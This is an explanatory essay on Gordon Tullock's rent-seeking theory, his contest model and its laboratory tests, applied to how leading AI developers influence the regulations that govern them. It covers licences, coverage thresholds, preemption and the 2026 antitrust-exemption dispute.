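# Tullock's rent-seeking theory and AI regulation: how leading AI companies influence the rules that govern them

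## What rent seeking is, and what AI companies can gain or lose from regulation

Rent seeking means spending resources to obtain or keep extra income through government action, without producing anything new. The economist Gordon Tullock described it in a 1967 article on tariffs, monopolies and theft, and Anne Krueger, also an economist, named it in 1974. The idea belongs to public choice, a branch of economics which assumes that people pursue their own interests in politics much as they do in markets. It is relevant to AI because governments are writing rules for the most capable models, and the companies that build those models often help draft them.

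### Economic rent

An economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, a biography by the economist David Henderson, describes it as the amount producers receive minus the least they would have accepted. A surgeon who earns 300,000 a year but would do the same job for 200,000 collects a rent of 100,000.

Talent, luck and invention all create rents, but the rents that matter for regulation are extra profits created by a government rule. For example, if the law keeps competitors out, a firm that would be willing to sell at 10 can charge 12.

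### Tullock's argument

In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1 percent of national output. Other economists made similar estimates for monopolies and tariffs, and most of their figures were just as small. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) reprints a table of them, including 0.01 percent for American monopoly in 1954, 0.18 percent for German tariffs, and at most 1 percent for British tariffs. These results were awkward for economists, who had condemned monopolies and tariffs for decades. Tullock's 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, opens with Robert Mundell's warning that unless somebody re-examined the tools behind such studies, people would conclude that economics was no longer important.

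Tullock thought the tools left something out, as a small example shows. Suppose a product costs 10 to make, competition holds its price at 10, and buyers take 100 units. A new rule then keeps some sellers out. The price rises to 12 and sales fall to 80, while the cost stays at 10.

Buyers no longer buy 20 of the units they used to. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, those units were worth between 10 and 12 to buyers, or 11 on average, so each lost sale destroys a gain of about 1, for a total loss of 20. Buyers pay 2 more than before for each of the other 80 units, and the protected sellers receive the extra 160.

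Economists before Tullock counted only the 20 as a cost to society. They treated the 160 as a mere transfer from buyers to sellers, but as Richard Posner's *Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1975) explains, the chance of such profits draws resources into the effort to win them. A firm that expects to collect 160 from the rule will pay any amount below 160 to get it, if it has to. If four firms each have an equal chance of being the one protected, each could rationally spend up to 40, and three of them will get nothing in return. This spending is a loss to society because the lawyers, consultants and executives who work on winning the rule are not making anything that anyone wants to buy. The total cost to society is therefore between 20 and 180, depending on how much of the 160 is spent on seeking the rule. That is between 2 and 18 percent of the 1,000 that buyers originally spent.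 The buyers stand to lose the full 180, so they also have reason to spend money on stopping the rule, and Tullock wanted to count that spending too.

Tullock compared rent seeking to theft. Stealing a wallet doesn't change the total amount of money in the world, but the thief has used time and tools, and the victim has bought locks. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, point out that the waste comes before the theft, because all the thieves, including those who end up with nothing, have already used up their time and equipment when the money changes hands.

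The argument also explained why Harberger's numbers were so low. Harvey Leibenstein had suggested in 1966 that protected firms grow slack and let their costs rise, which hides their profits. Tullock doubted this, because an owner who keeps the profit still has a strong incentive to pursue it. Suppose a firm invests $99 in driving out its competitors and then earns a monopoly profit of $100. Proper accounts will show a profit of $1, so a researcher who looks at profits will find almost no sign of monopoly.

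Three journals rejected Tullock's article before the then obscure *Western Economic Journal* took it, and few people read it. The idea spread after Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), independently reached much the same conclusion by studying import licences in India and Turkey. Krueger observed that where officials handed out licences in proportion to a factory's capacity, a firm could sensibly build capacity it did not intend to use, just to qualify for more. Krueger also argued that bribes can waste resources rather than simply transfer money to officials. If an official post pays well in bribes, people will compete for it, and they may spend years on credentials or sit unemployed while they wait for an opening.

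Krueger put the value of rents in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income, most of it from import licences. This figure is the value of the prizes, though later writers have often misread it as the amount Indians spent on rent seeking. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) corrects this misreading, although it attaches the 7.3 percent to Turkey, and notes that the value of the rents gives only an upper bound on the spending. Nobody observed the spending itself. Hillman and Long say this is still normal, because the resources that go into such contests are mostly invisible and the winners tend to credit their own competence. Tullock later used a formal model of a contest to examine how close firms come to spending the full value of the prize.

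### What rent seeking is not

Much of the effort that firms put into competing for customers also cancels out. Two soap makers may advertise against each other and end up with the customers they started with, and three laboratories racing for one patent may run the same experiments in secret. In the opening essay of *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), Tullock argues that this is not rent seeking. Although some effort is duplicated, such competition usually produces better soap or a new invention, and nobody knows the ideal way to coordinate it. According to Charles Rowley, who edited the volume, Tullock preferred to define rent seeking more narrowly, as spending on lobbying for special privileges that make society as a whole poorer. An AI company that earns unusually high profits because its model is better than the others is therefore collecting a harmless rent, but it becomes a rent seeker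 if it spends money lobbying for a law that keeps competitors from catching up.

Lobbying is harder to classify as rent seeking because it can also give legislators information they need. A legislator who wants to require safety tests for AI models needs to know which tests exist, how long they take and what they miss, and many of the people who know work for the developers. When they explain it, the company has spent money on influence, but the public also benefits because the rule is less likely to be foolish. The same meeting can serve the company's interests too. An engineer may truthfully explain that one definition of a "large" model is technically clumsy, and the better definition may happen to leave out the engineer's employer. A record of who met whom is therefore not enough to tell whether the lobbying informed the legislator, sought rents or did both.

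Regulatory capture is a situation in which a rule or a regulator serves the regulated firms at the public's expense. Rent seeking is an activity, and it can fail, since a company may spend heavily on seeking a favour and not get it. Capture can also happen with little spending, for instance when an agency has no experts of its own and gradually adopts the industry's view of what is feasible. Lobbying expenditure alone therefore cannot show whether capture has occurred.

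Estimates of the cost of rent seeking depend greatly on how it is defined. In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist Edgar Browning criticized a book that put the cost of America's "transfer society" at about $549 billion in 1997. That total included $154 billion for national defence, $33 billion for police, and spending on snowmobile locks. The only item Browning thought might be rent seeking in Tullock's sense was lobbying, at $7.5 billion.

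### Why avoiding a burden is worth as much as winning a benefit

Browning quotes a passage from Tullock's 1971 article on the cost of transfers, in which Tullock counts as waste both what people spend to get a transfer and what they spend to resist one away from themselves. Suppose a proposed duty would cost a company 50 million. Lobbying that cuts the chance of the duty from 60 to 40 percent is worth 10 million to the company (20 percent of 50 million), the same as lobbying that raises its chance of a 50 million subsidy from 40 to 60 percent.

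The two cases can differ for society. According to an essay from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), plenty of lobbying is defensive, such as when businesses plead with the government not to disrupt their supply chains with new tariffs. This lobbying uses up resources and produces no goods, but the country is better off if it prevents a tariff that would have cost the country more than the lobbying did. Similarly, whether the public benefits when a developer defeats an AI rule depends on whether the rule was any good.

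It isn't always obvious whether a regulation burdens a company or benefits it. Tullock notes that alcohol and cigarette makers seemed delighted with restrictions on their television advertising. Each company had been advertising largely to offset the others' ads, and the law let them all stop at the same time.

### What governments can give AI developers, or impose on them

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI competes with them. These four are the incumbents. The challengers are smaller laboratories, start-ups and groups that publish models for anyone to download, and a rule that hurts one of them may not affect another.

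Both sides have a lot riding on a fairly short list of measures:

- Licences. A government could forbid companies to train or sell certain models without permission. A company with a licence faces fewer competitors, as Krueger's importers did, and a company still waiting for one loses time.
- Testing duties. Developers may have to check their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, or pay a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or audits safety practices. This costs money and can delay a release.
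- Coverage thresholds. A threshold is the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a rule applies to a developer. Moving it can release a company from a law altogether, or bring a competitor in. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would vary its duties with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
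- Preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. It spares developers the expense of following many different state laws, and it can also remove a strict state law and put something milder in its place.
- Export controls. Limits on selling advanced chips or models abroad cost the sellers revenue. They also hold back foreign competitors, which a domestic developer with little business in those countries may welcome.

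A single bill can bring an AI company both gains and losses. A House draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers. A developer valuing the draft would have to weigh the disclosure duty against the relief from state law.

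Governments can also exempt companies from antitrust law, and whether AI developers should get such an exemption was disputed in autumn 2026. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit output. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that month on an attempt in the Senate to write an exemption into law. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is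 business slang for whatever keeps competitors away from an established firm. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

An agreement among AI companies to slow development may be a cartel. But a slowdown may also make the technology safer, and companies may be unable to agree on one while they risk being sued for it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already accommodate such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation, or whether it needs special protection. Tullock saw the same difficulty in the soap industry. He wrote that a plan to coordinate soap makers' advertising would undoubtedly save money, but that people would have many motives to use it as "a subtle, or possibly, not-so-subtle, method of cartelizing the industry". An antitrust exemption for AI developers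 could likewise make the technology safer while also helping them form a cartel.

### What would count as an advantage

Helping to draft a regulation gives a frontier developer an advantage only if the result leaves it better off relative to its competitors. Evidence that the company took part and was pleased with the result doesn't show this. Suppose a law requires an annual audit that costs 5 million regardless of a company's size. The audit would cost a developer with revenue of 5 billion 0.1 percent of its revenue, and a challenger with revenue of 50 million 10 percent, so the larger company would gain an advantage even though its own costs rose. If the law exempted companies with revenue below 500 million, the challenger would gain the advantage instead.

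If preemption reduces the regulatory burden equally for every developer in the country, the industry gains a rent, perhaps at the public's expense, but no developer gains an advantage over another. It also matters which developers gain, because a rule may give all the frontier developers an advantage over their challengers, or give one of them an advantage over the rest.

The comparison also needs a baseline, which is the rule officials would have written without the company's help. Nobody can observe that rule, so the nearest substitutes are earlier drafts, companies' requests, and the versions that governments adopted where the companies had less say. If a clause changed after a developer asked for the change, and it costs competitors more than it costs the developer, that is good evidence of an advantage. The evidence is stronger if officials had no other reason to make the change.

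## Tullock's model of a contest for a government favour, and its laboratory tests

Firms will not sensibly spend more to win a government favour than it is worth, and they may spend much less. Rent dissipation is the share of a prize's value that the contestants together spend trying to win it. The first researchers to estimate the cost of rent seeking mostly assumed that this share was 100 percent. In 1980 Tullock published a model for calculating it.

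The article's title, "Efficient Rent Seeking", does not describe its contents well. Lockard and Tullock (2001) write in *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, a collection of papers on the model, that Tullock had stumbled on a paradox in the competition for rents and asked William Hunter, a former research assistant, to work out some examples. Tullock then gave a seminar on the paradox under that title, for reasons "he cannot recall (but probably bad)".

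### How the model works

Suppose several firms want a favour that only one of them can have, and that is worth V to the winner. Each firm decides how much to spend without seeing what the others spend, and the losers don't get their money back. Tullock treated spending like buying lottery tickets, so a firm that accounts for 30 percent of the total spending has a 30 percent chance of winning.

A formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning is a contest success function. Tullock's version raises each firm's spending, x, to a power r. With n firms, the chance that firm i wins is

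xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures how strongly the outcome responds to spending. When r is 1, the contest is a plain lottery, and a firm that outspends its only rival two to one wins two times in three. When r is 2, the same firm wins four times in five. When r is 0, spending makes no difference, and when r is very large, the biggest spender is almost certain to win, as in an auction where the losers also pay their bids.

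A firm's expected profit is its chance of winning times V, minus what it spends. It pays to keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to the expected winnings, and to stop when it adds exactly one. Economists call this stopping rule the first-order condition. If S stands for the rivals' spending, each amount raised to the power r and then added up, the condition is

r xᵢʳ⁻¹ S V / (xᵢʳ + S)² = 1

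The best amount for one firm therefore depends on what the others spend, and theirs depends on what it spends. The usual way out is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing only its own. If the firms are all alike, there should be an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount, x. Then S is (n − 1)xʳ, and the condition shrinks to r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1. Rearranging it gives two results:

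each firm's spending = r(n − 1)V / n²

total spending as a share of the prize = r(n − 1) / n

With two firms, r = 1 and a prize of $100 million, each firm spends $25 million, so together they spend half the value of the prize. Both would be better off if neither spent anything, since each would still win half the time. But if one spent nothing, the other could win with a token payment, so both keep spending.

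Adding contestants makes each of them spend less and all of them together spend more. Four firms would spend $18.75 million each, or $75 million in total, and ten would spend $9 million each, or $90 million. Here is the share of the prize that the formula gives for several values of r:

| Contestants | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 38% | 75% | 113% | 150% |
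| 10 | 45% | 90% | 135% | 180% |

The entries above 100 percent are the paradox. In these cases, the firms together spend more than the favour is worth, so each expects a loss. That can't be an equilibrium, because each firm could avoid the loss by spending nothing. The first-order condition finds a point where small changes in spending don't help, but it does not rule out a gain from spending nothing. The formula fails once r exceeds n / (n − 1), where each firm's expected profit turns negative. This limit is 2 for two firms, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten.

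The outcome past the limit depends on r. If r is 1.5 and there are four firms, three can each spend a third of the prize and break even while the fourth stays out. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* shows that firms can keep joining until nobody expects a profit only when r is between 1 and 2. At r = 1 or less, there is always some profit left for one more entrant, and above 2, even two firms would lose money. No fixed level of spending is then an equilibrium, because a rival can exploit any amount a firm settles on, so the firms have to choose their spending at random. Their combined spending may sometimes exceed the prize, but not on average, since each firm can always guarantee itself a result of zero by spending nothing.

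The theory doesn't determine which of the four firms should stay out, and if all four did, any one of them could win for a dollar. Lockard and Tullock still considered the paradox unsolved in 2001. They thought there was a logical solution, "even if we do not know what it is".

### Three invented contests between an incumbent and its challengers

Firms that fight over a regulation seldom have equal amounts at stake. The next three examples show what happens when firms differ in their stakes or in some other way. All the figures are invented, and r is 1 throughout.

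Suppose first that a testing rule would be worth $900 million to an incumbent and would cost a single challenger $100 million. The challenger's prize is the loss it avoids. Call the incumbent's spending a and the challenger's b, both in millions. Another million from the incumbent raises its chance of winning by b / (a + b)², and another million from the challenger raises the challenger's chance by a / (a + b)². Each side stops when that gain, multiplied by its own stake, equals the million it costs:

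900b / (a + b)² = 1 and 100a / (a + b)² = 1

Together these imply that a is nine times b, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. The incumbent spends $81 million, the challenger spends $9 million, and the incumbent gets its rule 90 percent of the time.

The challenger gains almost nothing from taking part. Spending $9 million cuts its chance of losing $100 million from 100 percent to 90 percent. That reduction is worth $10 million, so the challenger comes out only $1 million ahead. A challenger short of cash might reasonably stay out. The contest is also cheap for the incumbent. If the challenger also had $900 million at stake, each side would spend $225 million, and the incumbent would win only half the time.

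Suppose there are nine challengers and the rule would cost each of them $100 million. Together they have as much at stake as the incumbent. If they acted as one company, they and the incumbent would each spend $225 million and win half the time. But each challenger decides separately how much to spend. When the incumbent is spending $81 million and the challengers a total of $9 million, another million from the challengers would raise their chance of defeating the rule by one percentage point. That is worth $9 million to the nine companies together but only $1 million to the company that pays, so none of them has a reason to spend more. The nine challengers together spend the same $9 million that one challenger did, and the incumbent again wins 90 percent of the time.

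The model doesn't determine how the nine companies divide the lobbying cost. Each might pay $1 million, or one might pay the full $9 million. Together they spend $216 million less on lobbying than they would if they acted as one company, but they expect to lose $360 million more from the rule.

The economist Mancur Olson made this free-rider argument famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group enjoys a benefit regardless of who paid for it, each member would rather let the others pay. The problem gets worse as the group grows, because each member receives a smaller share of what its contribution achieves. A few firms with large stakes will therefore often organise better than many firms or consumers with small ones, even when the many have more to lose in total. Large groups can overcome this if they can force people to join or offer something only members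 receive, such as cheap insurance. Incumbents may also free-ride on each other, since a rule that helps four frontier developers also helps those that didn't lobby for it.

In the last example, the incumbent and one challenger each have $100 million at stake, but the incumbent's spending counts four times as much because it is in the room when officials draft the rule. An hour of its engineers' time goes straight into the discussion of the text. The challenger has to write letters and look for someone who will pass them on. The incumbent's chance of winning is now 4a / (4a + b), and the stopping conditions become

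400b / (4a + b)² = 1 and 400a / (4a + b)² = 1

so a and b must be equal. Each side spends $16 million, and the incumbent wins 80 percent of the time. Total spending is $32 million, where an even contest over the same stakes would have had $50 million. The challenger holds back because its money achieves so little, and the incumbent can then win comfortably without spending more. If the incumbent's money counted 99 times as much, each side would spend a little under $1 million and the incumbent would win 99 percent of the time.

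Low spending therefore doesn't prove that a company has either low or high influence. Two evenly matched companies with $64 million each at stake would also spend $16 million apiece, and each would win half the time, so the lobbying records of the two contests would look identical. To tell the contests apart, one would have to know each side's stake and access, and how the rule came out.

Tullock's formula makes each side's chances depend on the ratio of their spending, which limits how literally these figures can be taken. A single dollar is certain to win if nobody else spends, so the model always has both sides spending something. Other economists have used formulas based on the difference in spending, under which a weaker side may spend nothing. That seems closer to the position of a small AI company that has never hired a lobbyist.

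### The Tullock paradox

In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while government spending and regulation put hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. This apparent mismatch between spending on influence and the benefits it is supposed to buy is now known as the Tullock paradox.

Political contributions remain small compared with the government spending and subsidies at stake. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, compared what several industries gave to candidates and parties in 2000 with what they received from the government. Defence contractors gave $13.2 million, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. Crop producers and processors gave $3.3 million and received $22.1 billion in loans and price supports. By one earlier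 estimate, $192,000 of contributions in 1985 saved a sugar subsidy that would otherwise have lost a House vote and was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years.

Part of the gap exists because only some of the $134 billion paid to defence contractors is rent. The rest covers the cost of building weapons. If the rent were 5 percent of the contracts, to take an invented figure, the prize would be $6.7 billion. Tullock later gave another reason why rents are smaller than they look. He argued that voters would object to open gifts of cash, so politicians have to disguise their favours, and the disguise wastes much of the value before it reaches the recipient.

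Campaign donations are also only a small part of what firms spend on influence. Ansolabehere and colleagues report that interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times the $300 million they gave through political action committees, the funds through which American companies and unions donate to campaigns. The paradox remains even after these corrections. If the sugar industry spent ten times as much on lobbying as it gave in donations, the total would still be only about $2 million for a $5 billion subsidy.

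Another possibility is that firms pay little because they get little. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether donations change how members of Congress vote. In about three out of four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect, or more money was associated with less support. They then ran their own test on the US House from 1978 to 1994, using the 0 to 100 score that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives each member for voting its way. In a simple comparison, another $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while a change in the party that held the seat moved the score by more than 30. When they compared each member's scores only with that member's scores in other years, the effect of money disappeared. Most of the apparent influence seems to have come from firms giving to politicians who already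 agreed with them.

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most people donate, even though donations buy so little, for much the same reasons that they give to public radio. They care about the cause, find the election exciting or are asked by a friend. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, and the average gift was about $115. If donations were investments in government favours, as in Tullock's theory, they should grow as governments grow, but if they are a kind of consumption, they should grow with people's incomes. Spending on elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000 rose roughly in step with income, and government spending had no separate effect. Politicians can raise most of what they need from small donors, so companies have little to bargain with.

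The account fits corporate donors less well, because they do behave strategically, for example by favouring committee chairs and party leaders. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that companies may be buying access to legislators, and cite an estimate that an hour of a legislator's time costs around $10,000 in contributions. A company that officials have invited to help draft a rule gets hours of their time without donating.

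In some models, influence is cheap because many legislators compete for one donor's money. Ansolabehere and colleagues find this unrealistic, since high returns should attract other donors and bid the price up. But 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, and only 4 percent of committee contributions to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit.

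That objection is good if any company can buy influence at the same price, but weaker if influence depends on expertise or on years of working with an agency, as in the example where the incumbent's money counted four times as much. A newcomer to such a contest may have no reason to start spending, even if it can see that the incumbent is doing very well. Free-riding can also keep spending down, because most of the subsidy that a sugar grower's extra donation helps to win goes to other growers.

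The voting studies also leave out the stage of law-making at which a technical company is likely to matter most, because they examine votes on finished bills. A coverage threshold or the definition of a frontier model usually takes shape earlier, in drafts and committee meetings, and a legislator can vote entirely according to party and conscience on a text that a company helped to write. The studies are good evidence that donations rarely buy votes, but they provide little evidence about influence over the wording.

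### What happens when people play the game

It is hard to measure how much effort people put into a contest outside a laboratory, so economists run small contests in which they can record every bid. In a typical experiment, the researcher gives each subject, usually a student, some money to bid for a prize. A computer then draws the winner, with each subject's chance of winning in proportion to their bid, and nobody gets their bid back. The subjects may play about 30 rounds and are paid in real money.

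Millner and Pratt ran the first contest of this kind in 1989. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) describes how subjects competed for a prize of $8 in pairs that changed from round to round. With two players and r = 1, the model predicts that every subject will bid $2. The subjects bid significantly more on average, and their bids varied widely from person to person.

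Later experiments gave the same result. In 28 of the 30 that Sheremeta assembled, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72 percent. Two players who overspent by that much would each bid 43 percent of the prize, so together they would use up 86 percent of it instead of the half they would spend in equilibrium. In some experiments, subjects lost money on average. This overspending is the opposite of the puzzle in research on elections, which is why people spend so little.

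Confusion is one likely cause of overspending. A subject who picks a bid at random will spend, on average, half of the money available to them. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four and a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium bid is 22.5. Subjects who had 60 to spend bid 29.3 on average, and those who had 40 bid 21.0. The two experiments in the review without significant overspending had also capped bids well below the prize. Confusion would also explain why overspending grows with the number of players. Lim and colleagues found overspending of 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine.

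Overspending may first rise and then fall as subjects receive more money. In *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments*, a comment on Sheremeta's review, Chowdhury and Moffatt (2017) analysed the same data with a different statistical model and found support for this pattern.

Many subjects also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. Sheremeta ended one experiment by asking subjects to bid for a prize worth nothing. More than 40 percent bid something, and those who bid more had also tended to bid more for the real prize. Some may have thought that the experimenter expected a bid. But if the taste for winning is real, it affects how dissipation figures should be read. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson 2022) explains that contestants who value a prize at more than its money value will appear to overspend, even if their bids are sensible given what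 winning is worth to them. An executive who badly wants to beat a rival company, or who sincerely believes that a safety law will prevent a disaster, might appear to overspend for the same reason.

A mistake costs a player little money in these games, so it is hard to unlearn. With four players and a prize of $100, the equilibrium bid is $18.75 and the expected profit is $6.25. A player who bids twice as much while the others stick to the equilibrium still expects to make $2.50. Because each round ends in either a win or a loss, players have trouble noticing that difference. Subjects do cut their bids as they gain experience, but usually not all the way to the equilibrium. They come closer to it when the experimenter divides the prize in proportion to the bids instead of giving it all to one winner. Many fights over regulation end in a compromise that divides the prize in this way.

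It is hard to know how much of this carries over to companies. Companies make decisions in groups, and Sheremeta and Zhang found that pairs of subjects who decided together spent 25 percent less than individuals. Lobbyists also have far more practice than students. On the other hand, subjects spend more when the experimenter has given them the money than when they have earned it, and people who run a lobbying department are not spending their own money either. Competitors that can talk to each other may spend much less, since two contestants who were allowed to communicate in experiments usually agreed to bid close to nothing.

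Whether people overspend depends on the type of contest. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) reviews experiments on Tullock's lottery and two related designs. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays their own bid. In a rank-order tournament, the best performance wins, and performance depends on both effort and luck. According to Sheremeta, people also overspend in all-pay auctions, but their average effort in tournaments is close to the prediction.

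The model predicts the direction of changes in spending better than the level. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that subjects spend more when the prize is larger and less when the outcome depends more on luck, and that total spending rises or at least doesn't fall when more contestants take part. Weaker players also spend less when they face a stronger one, which lowers the total. Experimenters have found this discouragement effect in lotteries, auctions and tournaments. It explains the invented contests in which a challenger spent little and usually lost, so that part of the argument has fairly solid experimental support.

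### When groups compete

Experiments give less support to the free-rider argument. In a common design, two groups of four compete, each member decides how much to contribute, and the members of the winning group split the prize equally whether they contributed or not. In theory, up to three of the four could contribute nothing. But *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) found that subjects in such experiments spent up to five times the equilibrium amount and did very little free-riding.

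Olson's prediction about group size also failed. Kugler and colleagues set three people against five for a prize of 150, which the winners shared equally. According to the theory, members of the small group should contribute 7.8 each and members of the large group 2.8 each, for totals of about 23 and 14, so the small group should usually win. Instead, the large group was more likely to win. Two other teams compared contests between one person and a group of four with contests between two groups of four. Larger groups spent more in total, so the lone player was unlikely to win. Larger groups did better in every experiment on group size that Sheremeta reviewed.

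These results count against the example in which nine challengers spend no more than one would, but they don't refute it. Free-riding does occur in the laboratory. When Rapoport and Bornstein set three people against five, members of the larger group each contributed less than members of the smaller one, but there were enough of them to make up for it. The laboratory groups are also tiny, and everyone in them knows they are on a team. Companies that might oppose an AI rule compete with each other for customers, may not know that the rule is coming, and in some cases don't exist yet, so it would be a mistake to expect them to be as loyal to each other as four students on a team.

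Some companies may still manage to organise. When researchers let group members punish free-riders, groups spent up to nine times the equilibrium amount. Trade associations that can embarrass or expel members have a milder form of this power.

Another of Olson's predictions held up better. When one member of a group values the prize more than the others do, that member spends more and the others are more likely to free-ride, so the member who spends more sometimes ends up with less than the others. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. If it applies to AI companies, the one or two developers with the most at stake will pay for most of the lobbying, and the others' low lobbying budgets won't mean that they have nothing to gain.

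### What student subjects and a known prize leave out

The subjects in these experiments know exactly what the prize is worth, and it is usually worth the same to all of them. An AI company has to guess what a rule is worth, and may not know whether a testing requirement will cost it $5 million or $50 million, or whether the requirement will hold back a competitor at all. The prize in the experiments also stays the same however much the subjects spend, whereas a company that helps draft a rule can change its contents, and so influence both who wins and how much they gain.

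Subjects also know the contest success function, because the experimenter explains it. Nobody knows the value of r for a legislature or a regulator, and it may differ from one decision to the next. A little money or effort could decide a nearly tied committee vote, but no amount may be enough when the public is already furious about an issue.

The experiments are designed so that the money subjects spend only improves their chance of winning, which makes all of it waste from the group's point of view. Real lobbying may also contain useful information, and an experiment that leaves this out can't show how much of a company's lobbying budget is waste. In the usual design, a computer draws the winner, and nobody plays the official, who would have opinions, voters to answer to and a reputation to protect.

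Laboratory experiments are therefore better suited to testing whether people respond to an unequal contest as the theory predicts than to measuring how unequal a real contest is. The experimenter chooses the inequality, for example by programming the computer to give one side's money four times the weight. How much an AI company gains from helping to draft rules depends on how officials actually write them, which experiments with students cannot measure.

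## Four explanations of why AI companies ask to be regulated

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. AI companies have kept asking for rules since then. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes the journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who wrote that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, but Anthropic and OpenAI are now "begging for them". VandeHei and Allen took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. Political Wire suggested the companies may just want to block new competitors.

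Tullock's theory explains why a company would spend money to influence a rule, but not which rule it would want. AI companies may want rules that keep competitors out, or a weak rule instead of a stronger one. Their leaders may sincerely fear the technology and want all the leading developers to slow down. Or the companies may be trying to appease officials who could do them greater harm.

### Rules that keep competitors out

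The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which the government designs and runs mainly for the industry's benefit. A government has powers that companies lack, such as the power to forbid people to open a competing business. Companies bid for the use of these powers with money and votes. As in Olson's argument, a few companies with a lot at stake will usually outbid millions of consumers. Stigler expected established firms to prefer limits on new competitors over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it.

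One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which began deciding in 1938 which airlines could fly between American states. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, also cites the board, pointing out that it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, amended the theory in 1976 by arguing that officials also need consumers' support, so they won't give an industry everything it wants. In the earlier example, a product costs 10 to make, and buyers take 100 units at a price of 10 and 80 at a price of 12. If demand keeps falling at that rate, the most profitable price is 15. A rule that raises the price from 10 to 11 earns the producers 90 and costs buyers 95. Raising it from 14 to 15 earns the producers only another 10 and costs buyers 55. An official who wants support from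 both sides will therefore keep the price below 15. On Peltzman's account, a rule that favours the leading AI companies would probably also contain something for the public or for smaller developers. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, since an exemption for small companies no longer counts against it.

James Buchanan and Tullock used similar reasoning in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975) to explain why industries prefer limits on pollution to taxes on it. Suppose that making the same product causes pollution, and the government wants to cut output from 100 units to 80. A tax of 2 per unit would raise the price to 12, and the government would collect 160. If the government instead tells ten firms to make 8 units each rather than 10, the price also rises to 12, but the firms keep the 160. The limit works like a cartel agreement that the government enforces.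 It keeps the price up only if new firms can't start producing, since they would otherwise supply the missing 20 units and the price would fall back.

A rule can also help a company by raising its competitors' costs more than its own. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a testing rule adds $2 to a challenger's cost per customer but only $0.50 to the incumbent's, because the incumbent spreads the expense over far more customers. If the challengers' costs set the market price, the price will rise by about $2, and the incumbent will earn about $1.50 more per customer, even though it can truthfully complain that the rule raised its costs. The strategy fails if the price rises by less than the rule adds to the incumbent's own cost per customer.

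Companies rarely have to make the public case for such rules alone. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described their usual allies in a 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists supplied the moral argument, and the bootleggers got a day a week without legal competition. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, considers AI safety particularly susceptible to such coalitions. On this view, people who sincerely fear AI supply the moral argument, and the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied directly for favourable laws.

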